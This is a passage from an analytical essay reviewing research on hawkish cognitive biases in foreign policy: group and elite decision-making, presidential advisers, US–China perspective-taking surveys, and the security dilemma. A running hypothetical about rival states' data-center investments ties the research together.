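The economist Robin Hanson accepted that the biases lean toward hawks but questioned whether this is bad. In *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that overconfidence probably helped human ancestors because confidence is a credible signal of ability, and that it may help nations in the same way. *Foreign Policy* then printed a letter in which Hanson argued that false beliefs don't always have bad results. He gave the example that the best salespeople sincerely believe in their product whatever its quality. Hanson reproduces the letter and the reply in a later post.

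Kahneman and Renshon answered that human minds evolved when people lived in bands of fewer than 100. They saw no reason to think that the right level of aggression between those bands, even if natural selection had produced it, would still be right in an age of nuclear weapons. In *Disagreement Case Study*, Hanson protested that the letter had never called the biases perfect and had said that people could be too biased or not biased enough. He gave even odds that the hawkish bias is more adaptation than error. He assigned half of that probability to Caplan's suggestion that hawkish talk benefits individuals by making them look loyal, without benefiting the group. If Caplan is right, a cabinet could be full of ministers who advance their careers by taking hawkish positions that harm the country.

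Part of this dispute is about what "bias" means. For Kahneman and Renshon, a belief is biased if it is inaccurate in a predictable direction. Hanson was asking whether such a belief is useful. Both could be right about a minister who overrates Alda's army and, by sounding sure of it, frightens Boria into backing down. His overconfidence is much less useful if Boria's ministers are equally sure of themselves, since then neither side backs down.

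Kahneman and Renshon cited a war game by Dominic Johnson as evidence that overconfidence leads to war, but Johnson later defended such biases in *Strategic Instincts* (2020). According to a summary by Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre, the book argues that cognitive biases can contribute to political and strategic success, and challenges the common assumption that they only cause policy failures, disasters and wars. Its examples include overconfidence in the American Revolution and the attribution error in the Munich crisis of 1938, when readiness to attribute Hitler's actions to his character would have served Britain well. Johnson also accepts that confidence can turn into hubris and suspicion into paranoia. Historical examples chosen because a bias helped cannot show how often it helps. A minister suspicious enough to be right about Hitler might have been just as suspicious of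 a leader who only wanted to be safe.

Kahneman and Renshon had already granted part of this in 2007. They thought it perfectly reasonable to demand much better than even odds before accepting the promises of a dangerous adversary. They objected that the biases come on top of this deliberate caution. Suppose Alda's cabinet will accept an agreement only if it is at least 80 percent sure that Boria will comply. An unbiased reading of the evidence would make the ministers 85 percent sure, but their suspicion lowers their estimate to 70 percent, and they reject the deal. The 80 percent threshold already allowed for the danger of trusting Boria too easily, so the cabinet has counted that danger twice.

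## Do groups, advisers and officials make these errors too?

In most of the experiments behind Kahneman and Renshon's list, ordinary people answered a single question alone. But an Aldan minister who misreads Boria's data center has to persuade colleagues who have seen the same files, some of whom may have studied Boria for 30 years, and the prime minister can overrule them all. A cabinet's decisions might therefore be unbiased even if every member is biased, which political scientists call the *aggregation problem*. Some critics of psychological explanations expect discussion to cancel out individual errors. Others expect people who reach high office to make fewer errors.

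### What a group can and cannot cancel

Groups are good at removing errors that differ from person to person, but much worse at removing an error that everyone shares. Suppose the evidence justifies a 10 percent chance that Boria is greedy, but five Aldan ministers put the chance at 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 percent. Averaging their estimates removes the differences between them but gives 25 percent, which is still 15 points too high.

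Voting can enlarge a shared bias. Suppose 60 percent of ministers would choose a gamble if their staff described the options as losses, but only 40 percent would if the staff described the same options as gains. If five such ministers vote independently and the majority wins, the cabinet gambles 68 percent of the time with the loss description and 32 percent with the gain description, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 36.

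A real discussion could do better than a vote if one minister notices that the two descriptions are equivalent and convinces the others, or worse if a confident hawk speaks first and nobody wants to look naive. We can't work out by arithmetic which happens more often.

### Three experiments on groups

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large group experiments to test whether groups show three biases. Two of them, reactive devaluation and risk seeking in losses, are on Kahneman and Renshon's list. The third, which is not, is *intentionality bias*, the tendency to read an accidental or ambiguous act as deliberate. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, gave an everyday example in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* If a passerby brushes against us, we think nothing of it,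 but if the same person slams into us, we are more likely to think it was an attack. People treat the greater harm as evidence of intent.

The researchers compared people deciding alone with people deciding in groups. Some groups were flat, with equal members, and others were hierarchical, like a president's advisory team. Such an experiment measures a bias by giving different people two versions of a problem that differ only in something that should not matter, then comparing their answers. If groups corrected the bias, their answers to the two versions would differ less than individuals' answers did.

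Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as susceptible to the three biases as individuals, and that neither group structure significantly reduced them. More diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette that people who are losing may become more willing to take risks when they decide together, which is what one would expect from the voting arithmetic.

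The experiments are strong evidence that putting people in a group is not enough to remove a bias. They are weaker evidence that a well-run cabinet with its own staff and intelligence reports would also fail to remove it. A finding of "not significantly reduced" also allows for a reduction too small for the experiments to detect.

None of the three experiments tested the fundamental attribution error, which is a larger gap for anyone interested in rival investments. The closest bias they tested was intentionality bias, which concerns whether an act was deliberate. That can be in doubt when a Borian ship rams an Aldan one. But nobody thinks Boria built a data center by accident, and Alda's ministers disagree about why Boria wanted it. A group might be bad at judging whether an act was deliberate and better at judging the reason for it, or the reverse.

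### Do officials differ from everyone else?

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer took up the other objection, that officials are unlike the people psychologists usually study. Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The experiments gave 162 paired *treatments*. A treatment is whatever the experimenter varies, such as the supposed author of a peace plan. Kertzer asked whether each treatment changed the elites' answers by a different amount from the public's.

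The difference between elites and the public was statistically significant for only 39 of the 162 treatments, and for 19 after a correction for the number of tests (with 162 tests, about eight would look significant by chance alone). Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups.

Two political scientists at Berkeley then examined what lay behind this result. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that it survived many checks, but they also noticed that most of the treatments had done very little to anyone. If changing the author of a peace plan affects neither legislators nor voters, the two groups have responded identically, but only because neither responded at all. They may not have been paying attention. Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 treatments that were placebos,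 were not political or merely checked that participants had understood the experiment, and combined others that were nearly the same. The share of significant differences rose, and it rose further when they looked only at treatments that had worked on somebody:

| Treatments counted | Elites and public responded differently (after correction) |
|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 19 of 162 (12%) |
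| After removing 23 and combining similar ones | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Only those that significantly affected the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only those that significantly affected elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The last row probably overstates the gap. Experiments on elites tend to be small, and in a small sample an effect usually has to look large to reach significance. Selecting significant results therefore tends to pick cases in which the elites' result exceeds the public's partly by luck. Guntermann and Lenz caution that 28 and 30 are too few to support strong conclusions.

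Another of Guntermann and Lenz's comparisons bears more directly on hawkish biases. They separated out experiments on psychological biases that researchers had already established in both elites and the public. Subtracting their counts leaves 24 such treatments. Before correction for multiple tests, elites and the public differed significantly on five of these (21 percent) and on 27 of the other 66 (41 percent). So elites resembled the public more closely on the well-known biases than on the other treatments, as Guntermann and Lenz had expected. But this result is partly circular, since they chose the biases because elites were already known to have them. Small samples also hide real differences. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11 percent chance of detecting the effect it tests for.

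The meta-analysis therefore shows that experiments on the public can tell us something about officials, but not that any bias found in students will be equally strong among officials in a foreign ministry. Establishing that for a particular bias requires an experiment that tests officials for it.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 American elites and 20,479 members of the public, in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The raw correlation between the two groups' opinions was as low as 0.38 in one year (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match). After he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, it was never below 0.76. Much of the apparent effect of expertise on officials' opinions may therefore come from who becomes an official. Similar opinions don't show that the groups share a bias, though, since both could be right.

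Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran an experiment on sitting members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, about *costly signals*, acts with drawbacks that would deter a bluffing state from imitating them. As Kertzer summarizes the results, such signals changed both the politicians' and the public's estimates of how determined a country was. The politicians disagreed about how credible the signals were, and their judgments varied with their general views on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience. If experience corrected people's readings of other countries, it would probably have mattered more.

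Officials can also misread people they have good information about. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared 4,852 American foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on a stereotype of it. American officials can read opinion polls about Americans, but they have much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders want.

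### Hawks in the room

Kahneman and Renshon's argument is about a leader listening to advisers, so it matters whether advisers influence decisions. A president might appoint people who already agree with him, or hear everyone out and then do what he already intended. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson excluded Vice President Hubert Humphrey from discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. If presidents generally behaved like this, their advisers' hawkishness would only reflect their own.

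Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, tested this on the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Of these, 791 were formal National Security Council meetings and the rest were informal. The researchers divided the records into 104,504 uninterrupted remarks by 1,134 people, and classified the presidents' decisions as more conflictual or more cooperative.

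The hard part was deciding who counted as a hawk. Labeling people by what they recommended would have been circular, because the recommendations were part of what the researchers wanted to explain. They used biographies instead:

1. They took Cold War surveys of American foreign policy elites and scored each respondent's hawkishness from 15 questions, such as whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited.
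2. They trained a statistical model to predict that score from the respondent's background, including birth decade, sex, education, political party and military, combat or diplomatic experience.
3. They gave the model the same facts about each person in the meetings, and it returned an estimate of how hawkish someone with that background would tend to be.
4. They averaged the estimates for each meeting, in some versions giving more weight to people who spoke more often.

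Jost and colleagues illustrate the method with a 1954 National Security Council meeting. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, scores 0.721, Treasury Secretary George Humphrey 0.535, Vice President Richard Nixon 0.416 and President Dwight Eisenhower 0.384. The three advisers average 0.56 if each person counts once. In the short excerpt printed in the paper, Radford speaks twice and Nixon and Humphrey once each, so the average rises to 0.60 if each remark is counted separately.

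The example also shows a weakness of estimating hawkishness from a biography, which can only place someone among people with similar careers. Nixon comes out as less hawkish than the treasury secretary, although Jost and colleagues cite research that ranks him among the more hawkish Cold War presidents. Errors like this usually make a real relationship harder to detect, so they are more likely to have weakened the results than to have created them.

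Jost and colleagues found that advisers' estimated hawkishness predicted both the advice they gave and what presidents then did. Conflictual choices were more likely when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own hawkishness. The pattern also held up when they considered several ways presidents might have produced it by choosing whom to appoint or invite.

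They think advisers have this influence because leaders need help with more than the final choice. Advisers decide which information reaches the president. This was already a large power in the mid-1960s, when American ambassadors were cabling home 400,000 words a day. Advisers also tell the president what kind of problem he faces, such as whether the Korean conflict of 1950 was a civil war or an act of communist aggression. In Alda, the adviser who first describes Boria's data center as a "bid for dominance" may have done most of the persuading before anyone proposes a response.

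The records leave some doubt about cause and effect. A crisis can both bring generals into meetings and make force more likely, and statistical controls may not have removed this problem entirely. The meetings are also spread unevenly across presidents. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues reported in a 2023 draft that 889 of them, about a third, took place under Eisenhower, who ran an unusually formal advisory system. Only 131 took place under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan combined.

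Even if the influence is entirely real, it is not evidence of bias, because hawks may persuade presidents by being right. The finding is also compatible with doves being just as influential, since meetings with fewer hawks produced fewer conflictual choices. Kahneman and Renshon claim that hawks are more persuasive than they *should* be. Testing that with these records would require showing that hawks moved presidents further than equally extreme doves with equally good arguments, as graded by people who didn't know how events turned out.

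### First impressions and quick decisions

Groups can also err in how they revise their judgments. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) examines how groups judge an adversary's *resolve*, its willingness to stand firm in a dispute. According to co-author Kertzer's summary of the experiment, groups initially judged the adversary significantly more resolved than individuals did, then changed their estimates less when they received new information. The researchers suggest that first impressions may shape a small group's beliefs more than any later signal, even a costly one.

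If Alda's cabinet behaves like this, the timing of Boria's reassuring gesture matters a great deal. An offer to cap the data center might influence ministers while they are still forming their opinions separately. The same offer would have less effect a month later, after the cabinet has met and agreed on what Boria is like.

Updating less can be justified, though. If five ministers each bring separate evidence about Boria, the cabinet knows more than any one of them and should update less on new evidence. But if all five have read the same briefing, their agreement adds almost nothing, and the cabinet has no good reason to update less than one minister would. Real cabinets are probably somewhere in between.

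A high estimate of a rival's resolve isn't necessarily hawkish, either. A cabinet that thinks Boria will fight to the end over a disputed island may decide that the island isn't worth it. Resolve is how hard a rival will push for what it wants, whereas the attribution error concerns what it wants and why. The stubbornness is the more worrying result, because it could preserve a wrong reading of either kind.

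Making decisions quickly may favor hawkish choices more directly. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition favors retaliation and the *deterrence model*, the belief that standing firm prevents challenges while concessions invite them. They argue that slower, more analytical thought favors diplomacy. They found support for this in an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American Cold War foreign policy elites, and a case study of Reagan.

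Only the time-pressure experiment can isolate the effect of speed. In the other three, intuitive thinkers may differ from analytical ones in many other ways. The researchers think the intuition evolved because it helped human ancestors deter attackers, much as Hanson argued about overconfidence, so they don't regard it as a malfunction.

Their conclusion seems to conflict with Roderick Kramer's finding that imagining other players' motives made people more suspicious. Perhaps the effect depends on what people think about: working through the consequences of retaliation might restrain them, while brooding on an opponent's motives might make them more suspicious. That is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested the two side by side. If it is right, extra time would help Alda's cabinet in a sudden naval crisis but might do little to reduce its suspicion of Boria's data center, which ministers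 have had years to brood about.

### The experiment that is missing

Hardly any research directly tests how serving officials judge a rival's technology program, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The nearest evidence on the United States and China comes from paired surveys of their publics, which asked about military moves. The studies of groups and advisers also overlap in authorship, so they are less independent than they would be if separate teams had written them. Kertzer is an author of all of them except the replication. The meeting records are American, and Jost and colleagues believe they are the most complete collection for any country, so there is nothing comparable on how Chinese leaders argue with their advisers.

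In a simple experiment, researchers would give officials the same description of a large computing project, including its budget, customers and share of military use. Half the officials would read that a rival was building it, and half that a neutral country was. All of them would then estimate how far ambition, fear and profit explained the decision to build it. A difference between the halves could reflect bias, but it could also reflect true things that officials know about the rival. The researchers would therefore also need to vary the pressure on the builder, for instance by mentioning that another country had just doubled its capacity, and see whether officials made as much allowance for that pressure when the builder was the rival.

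Recruiting enough officials would be much harder. If 60 percent blamed ambition when the builder was the rival and 40 percent did when it was neutral, the researchers would need about 94 officials in each half of the study, or 188 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To study groups of five, they would need about 94 groups in each half, or 940 officials in all, because each group reaches only one decision. That is not many fewer than the 1,134 people whose remarks Jost and colleagues found in four decades of presidential meetings.

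Officials might also give the answer their government would want on record. And the description would have to be short, which could make any bias look larger than it is in practice. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) compared sparse and detailed versions of several survey experiments. In Kertzer's summary, presenting a scenario as hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding context weakened the effects. An analyst with a thick file on Boria may therefore be less easily swayed than someone reading a single paragraph, provided the people who compiled the file were not already biased against Boria.

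## Do Americans and Chinese read each other's military moves this way?

Ordinary citizens are much easier to recruit than officials, and researchers have run experiments on them in both countries. The closest test of the central claim about the United States and China is a paired survey experiment on the two publics by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024), *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. A survey of Americans alone could show only that Americans think China's navy is aggressive, which might be true. Surveying both publics let the researchers compare how Americans and Chinese people explained the same Chinese move.

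### Each side calls its own moves defensive

Abbe reports that the researchers collected their data in 2016 and used two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. Each country was therefore close to home in one scenario.

The researchers were looking for *security dilemma thinking*, in which people believe that their own country acts to defend itself and the other acts to gain something, and don't realize how their own country looks to the other side. Respondents in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. This pattern was stronger among Chinese respondents, who viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

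This is what we would expect if Alda and Boria were real but, like Bronfenbrenner's mirror image, it doesn't show who was wrong. Ordinary citizens have no inside knowledge of why their navy sent a ship, so they may only be expressing loyalty when they call the mission defensive.

A defensive motive is also not quite a situational explanation. Someone can believe that China acts only in self-defense because the Chinese are a peaceful people, which explains the act by character. The survey results therefore fit the attribution error, but they fit self-flattery at least as well, and Malle's meta-analysis found self-flattery to be the more reliable pattern.

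### When imagining the other side's view backfires

Many scholars have expected *perspective taking*, or working out how a situation looks to someone else, to calm the security dilemma by helping people see how threatening their own country looks. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this idea by asking some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first.

The request made Americans more willing to answer a de-escalation with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to answer one by escalating. The researchers concluded that their field had overstated the calming effects of empathy.

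Abbe gives two reasons for the Chinese result that are hard to reconcile. One is that Chinese respondents saw de-escalation as a signal of weakness. The other is that perspective taking strengthened their existing tendency to see American actions as signals of resolve rather than trust. Pressing forward is opportunism if Boria thinks Alda has pulled back out of weakness, but self-defense if Boria thinks Alda is as determined as ever and has only changed tactics. Alda should probably stand firmer in the first case and offer more reassurance in the second.

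On either reading, people seem to have imagined the rival they already believed in. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, likewise writes that the effect of perspective taking in the experiment depended on people's prior beliefs about the adversary. This could produce opposite average effects in two countries even if people in both reasoned the same way. Suppose perspective taking makes a trusting person 10 percentage points more likely to answer restraint with restraint, and a suspicious person 10 points less likely. The average then rises by 4 points in a country where 70 percent of people are trusting (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) and falls by 4 points in one where only 30 percent are.

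In a 2012 study described by Abbe, Daniel Ames and colleagues asked American adults about military activity in the South China Sea. The Americans preferred de-escalation but generally thought that Chinese citizens would prefer to escalate unilaterally. Respondents who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate.

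Competition seems to matter as much as nationality. When students in China's Zhejiang province played a money-sharing game with one another, taking their partner's perspective led them to send more money if the game was cooperative and less if it was competitive. In the competitive game, it also made them trust their opponent less, because they believed the opponent had little goodwill toward them. Jason Pierce and colleagues, who call perspective taking a "relational amplifier", found that it made people in competition more willing to lie.

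People can also guess wrong when they are sincerely trying to guess right. Landau-Wells surveyed 839 Americans about either climate change or illegal immigration. Some explained why they felt threatened by the issue, and the others guessed what people worried about it were afraid of. Those who thought the issue dangerous themselves guessed fairly well. The guesses of those who didn't fell within the range of real answers less often than random guesses would have, but their misses were closer than random misses. They had evidently tried, but with a mistaken idea of the people they were imagining. They were guessing about other Americans, and no one had a reason to deceive them. The task is harder for a Chinese respondent who thinks the United States has nothing to fear from China.

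Existing feelings affect people's judgments even when nobody prompts them to imagine anything. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, gave citizens of 11 neighboring countries a crisis scenario involving China. People who already disliked China were more likely to see it as determined, and Chubb warns that this could entrench their opposition to compromise. A Chinese government that tries to look determined may therefore convince mainly the people least willing to compromise with it.

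Perspective taking has reduced conflict in some studies. In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains when both sides took the other's perspective. They negotiated face to face, so they could check their guesses, which survey respondents can't do. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* tested whether the exercise makes Americans more supportive of international cooperation, and Landau-Wells reports that it did so only for people with particular partisan leanings. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyzed data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States and found that perspective taking reduced people's preference for escalation, while nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views. This conflicts with the Chinese result from 2016. The two may both be right, because average support for escalation across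 many questions can fall even when answers to one kind of move, such as a conciliatory one, become more hostile.

The American result may also have changed since 2016. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center surveys that Abbe cites. Abbe conjectures that if perspective taking amplifies what people already believe, a more suspicious American public might now respond as the Chinese public did. But the trend has partly reversed. In 2026, 27 percent of Americans viewed China favorably, up from 14 percent in 2023, while 71 percent still viewed it unfavorably.

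### Four facts that should have been calming

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried a different approach. They ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Instead of asking people to imagine the other side's view, they prompted them to consider four things that scholars have thought might ease the dilemma:

- **Distinguishability.** Outsiders can sometimes tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, as Jervis pointed out.
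- **Economic interdependence.** Two countries that trade heavily would both lose a great deal in a war.
- **Nuclear weapons.** A country that can retaliate with them is very hard to conquer, so it can afford to worry less about its rival's other forces.
- **Reciprocity.** The other side is caught in the same dilemma and may be arming out of fear.

None of the prompts easily reduced perceived threat. Bell and Quek consider this consistent with the more pessimistic theories, in which the security dilemma is relatively hard to resolve.

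A survey prompt is a weak test of some of these ideas, though. Most people in both countries presumably already know that the two trade with each other and have nuclear weapons, so a reminder adds little. Trade and nuclear weapons may already have reduced suspicion, and an experiment that only mentions them could not detect this. The prompt about distinguishability is also weak, because asking people to think about the distinction doesn't make a dual-use ship or missile any easier to classify.

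The failure of the fourth prompt is more informative, because the people in Butterfield's account don't know that the other side is afraid too. If people hear this and remain just as suspicious, ignorance of the rival's fear can't be the whole problem. They may not have believed the claim.

### Feeling strong and feeling threatened

Caleb Pomeroy, who co-wrote the research on quick decisions, argued in 2025 that a sense of power makes people see more threat, whereas most theories of international politics assume that a stronger country feels safer. The idea comes from research on individuals. A boss can get by knowing less about employees than they know about the boss, because the boss depends on them less. In the same way, people who feel that their country is powerful pay less attention to what others are doing and rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs. In a rivalry, those beliefs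 often include suspicion of the other side.

In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbor would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that there was a 10 percent chance that the neighbor would eventually attack with nuclear weapons. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and that a strike on the neighbor's nuclear sites had a 90 percent chance of success. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10 percent chance of success. Those with the more powerful country rated the threat higher, by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was small, but a conventional theory would predict one in the opposite direction. The gap was larger among people who had said beforehand that other countries often have aggressive intentions toward China.

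Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults in May 2024, adding a third group whose country was much weaker than the neighbor and whose strike had only a 5 percent chance of success. The differences between the strongest and weakest groups were:

| What participants rated | Scale | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbor probably has aggressive intentions | 7-point | +0.24 |
| Nearby countries will soon build nuclear weapons too | 7-point | +0.15 |
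| The situation is urgent | 7-point | +0.37 |
| Risky military action now is better than possible losses later | 7-point | +0.96 |
| Confidence in one's own assessment of the threat | 10-point | +0.45 |
| Support for attacking the nuclear sites | 10-point | +1.21 |

The largest number in the table is the least surprising, because people don't need a bias to prefer a strike that will probably work over one that will probably fail. Pomeroy treats agreement with the statement about risky action, along with urgency and confidence, as a sign of intuitive thinking, and finds that the three together account for the whole effect on perceived intentions. But better odds of success could raise that agreement directly, so the finding is weaker support for the mechanism than it appears. The effect on perceived intentions is harder to explain without bias, because a neighbor doesn't become more aggressive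 when one's own bombers improve.

Another American experiment avoided this problem by varying how quickly people had to answer, instead of varying power. People who had to answer quickly about a future crisis over Taiwan were more likely to see China as a serious threat and to think it had aggressive intentions.

Outside experiments, Pomeroy found the same association in a 2020 survey of 245 members of Russia's elite. Those who thought Russia's power had grown saw a greater threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. In 142 million words of American government documents from the Cold War, words for American strength appeared closer than words for American weakness to words for Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese threats. Neither finding establishes cause. The Russian respondents may have absorbed a government line that Russia is both strong and surrounded by enemies, although the association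 remained after Pomeroy controlled for ruling-party membership. American officials may have mentioned their country's strength when they were worried about a threat.

Pomeroy thinks the most worrying case for the United States and China is one in which both feel they have the advantage. Each would then see more hostility in the other and think itself better able to respond to it. Since the advantage is relative, at least one of them would be mistaken. Two governments that both accepted they were about equal should be less suspicious, because in Beijing the people who led an equal country were the calmer group. On this theory, a rising power may also be more fearful than a declining one, which reverses a common expectation.

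### The cultural puzzle

Chinese respondents' greater suspicion is odd given what cultural psychologists have found. In 1994 Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found that Chinese news reports tended to explain murders by the killer's situation, while American reports concentrated on the killer's personality and attitudes. Abbe's review describes similar differences in controlled experiments. When Americans predicted whether a previously helpful person would help again, they tended to disregard the new situation, even if helping meant missing another commitment. Koreans considered both the person's history and the situation.

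Some evidence even suggests that Chinese people are better at taking another person's perspective. In a 2007 experiment by Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar, students followed instructions to move objects around a grid from a "director" who could not see all of it. Sixty-five percent of the Americans asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at least once because they had considered an object hidden from the director. Only one Chinese student did so, and only once. But another team later used a similar task and found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults.

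The surveys found that Chinese respondents judged an American patrol less charitably than Americans judged a Chinese one. This is the opposite of what one might expect if Chinese observers are readier to consider circumstances and see other viewpoints.

The cultural difference may be smaller than it looked. Anjie Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Americans and Chinese 12 cognitive tasks under standardized conditions and, in Abbe's summary, found very few differences, even on some tasks that had shown them before. Abbe notes that this could mean the two groups are alike, or that being tested makes people behave alike. Either way, it would be unwise to use a newspaper's explanation of a murder to predict how someone in Beijing will explain a naval exercise.

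Another possibility is that the murder reports and the naval surveys don't conflict, because the murder research concerned individuals and the United States is a group. Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues found in 2000 that when people wanted a quick, definite answer, Americans explained behavior by the dispositions of individuals and Chinese participants by the dispositions of groups. Someone who blames circumstances for a murderer's crime may still think that America as a nation seeks to dominate.

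A situational explanation can also be hostile. A Chinese observer might think American presidents confront China because voters and arms companies push them to, and this would give the observer no reason to expect the patrols to stop.

These points remove the apparent contradiction, but they don't explain why Chinese respondents were more suspicious than Americans. One reason may be that Chinese respondents draw a sharper line between insiders and outsiders. Abbe suggests that in East Asian cultures, where social networks are more stable, perspective taking may mainly serve relationships within the group and do less to weaken stereotypes of outsiders. In one experiment, after imagining life from another person's point of view, Singaporeans endorsed more stereotypes about age and race than Americans did. But support for this explanation is mixed, because another study in Singapore found that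 people who habitually took others' perspectives stereotyped less. Bias against outsiders is also common in every culture.

History gives Chinese citizens a more specific reason for suspicion. Chinese leaders often invoke the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took territory from it. Scobell and He (2026) argue that Beijing's leaders act from an instinctive fear that the United States means to break up China and end Communist Party rule, rather than from a master plan for world domination. They see the leaders as confident in the short term but more worried about the long term. The Strategist's *The ‘regime security dilemma’ in US–China relations* adds that the Party counts ideological dominance as part of national security, so American policies and even the work of private organizations could look threatening when Washington thought it was cooperating.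 Both works describe the leadership, but schools and state media pass much of its view on to the public.

The third candidate is American policy. The United States has defense treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, while China has no ally near the United States. Abbe notes that the latest US defense strategy uses less accusatory language but still makes China the primary target of deterrence. A Chinese citizen who thinks American forces are in the region to constrain China has some basis for that view, although constraining China and attacking it are very different aims. The trade war and the chip export controls can't have produced the gap found in 2016, because both came later.

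Even where the suspicion has a real basis, it can go too far. *Loss and Containment*, published by APLN, a research network on Asia-Pacific security, argues that Beijing treats America's allies as pawns and overlooks how far Japan, South Korea and Australia are acting for their own reasons, including in response to Chinese coercion. Alda's ministers made the same mistake when they ruled out their own data center as the cause of Boria's second one.

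History and policy seem to explain the difference better than culture does. They give Chinese people reasons to distrust the United States in particular, whereas a general cultural habit of thought would affect their views of Brazil just as much. The 2016 survey can't separate the effects of history from those of policy, because every respondent had lived with both.

### Citizens and cabinets, ships and servers

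The American and Chinese publics do not make their countries' military decisions. Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015) says that what people in each country believe about the other is likely to influence their own country's foreign policy, directly or indirectly. But leaders can ignore public suspicion or encourage it when it suits them. Some Chinese respondents may also have given the answers they thought their government wanted. Of these studies, only the Russian survey questioned anything like an elite, and it included journalists, academics and business people.

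Officials sometimes describe the same pattern in themselves. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military maneuvers, including missile fire into Japan's exclusive economic zone. According to Abbe, American leaders later observed that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint. Abbe thinks that the months of delay before the visit, and China's strong signals after it, helped each side understand the other's motives and avoid a larger crisis.

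The paired surveys also concern conventional military confrontation, and AI investments could arouse either more suspicion or less. A data center's military use is harder to judge from outside than a warship's, which leaves more room for suspicion. But companies all over the world build data centers to make money, which gives a data center an obvious innocent explanation that a warship lacks.

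## When is suspicion of a rival a mistake, and when is it sound inference?

A Chinese citizen who calls an American patrol aggressive may be biased or may be right, and we can't tell which from the surveys. The security dilemma can arise without bias, and some scholars think growing suspicion can too. A country that means to attack must first arm, so it makes sense to fear a country more once it starts arming. The political scientist Andrew Kydd put this argument into mathematical form in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). In his model of an arms race, two unbiased states don't know each other's aims, and a buildup by one can rationally increase the other's fear.

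Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, two governments free of every bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list would still be rivals, and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing is not in itself evidence that either has misjudged the other. Suspicion is a mistake only when it goes beyond what the evidence supports.

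### Security-seeking and greedy states

To judge how much suspicion the evidence supports, we need some idea of what kinds of state there are and how each would behave. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that a state's best strategy depends on its motives, its military capabilities and what it knows about its adversary's motives. He distinguishes states that want only security from greedy states, which want gains even when they are already secure.

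In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser uses the word "greedy" instead of the more usual "aggressive" or "expansionist" because those words don't distinguish between greed and fear as reasons for expanding. A state may take territory for either reason, so even conquest doesn't prove greed. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Japan, which invaded China and Southeast Asia partly to secure supplies it would need in wartime.

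Kydd's later work defines the two types by what they prefer. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate it with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Security-seeking state | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It arms while the other shows restraint | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It shows restraint while the other arms | −1 | −1 |

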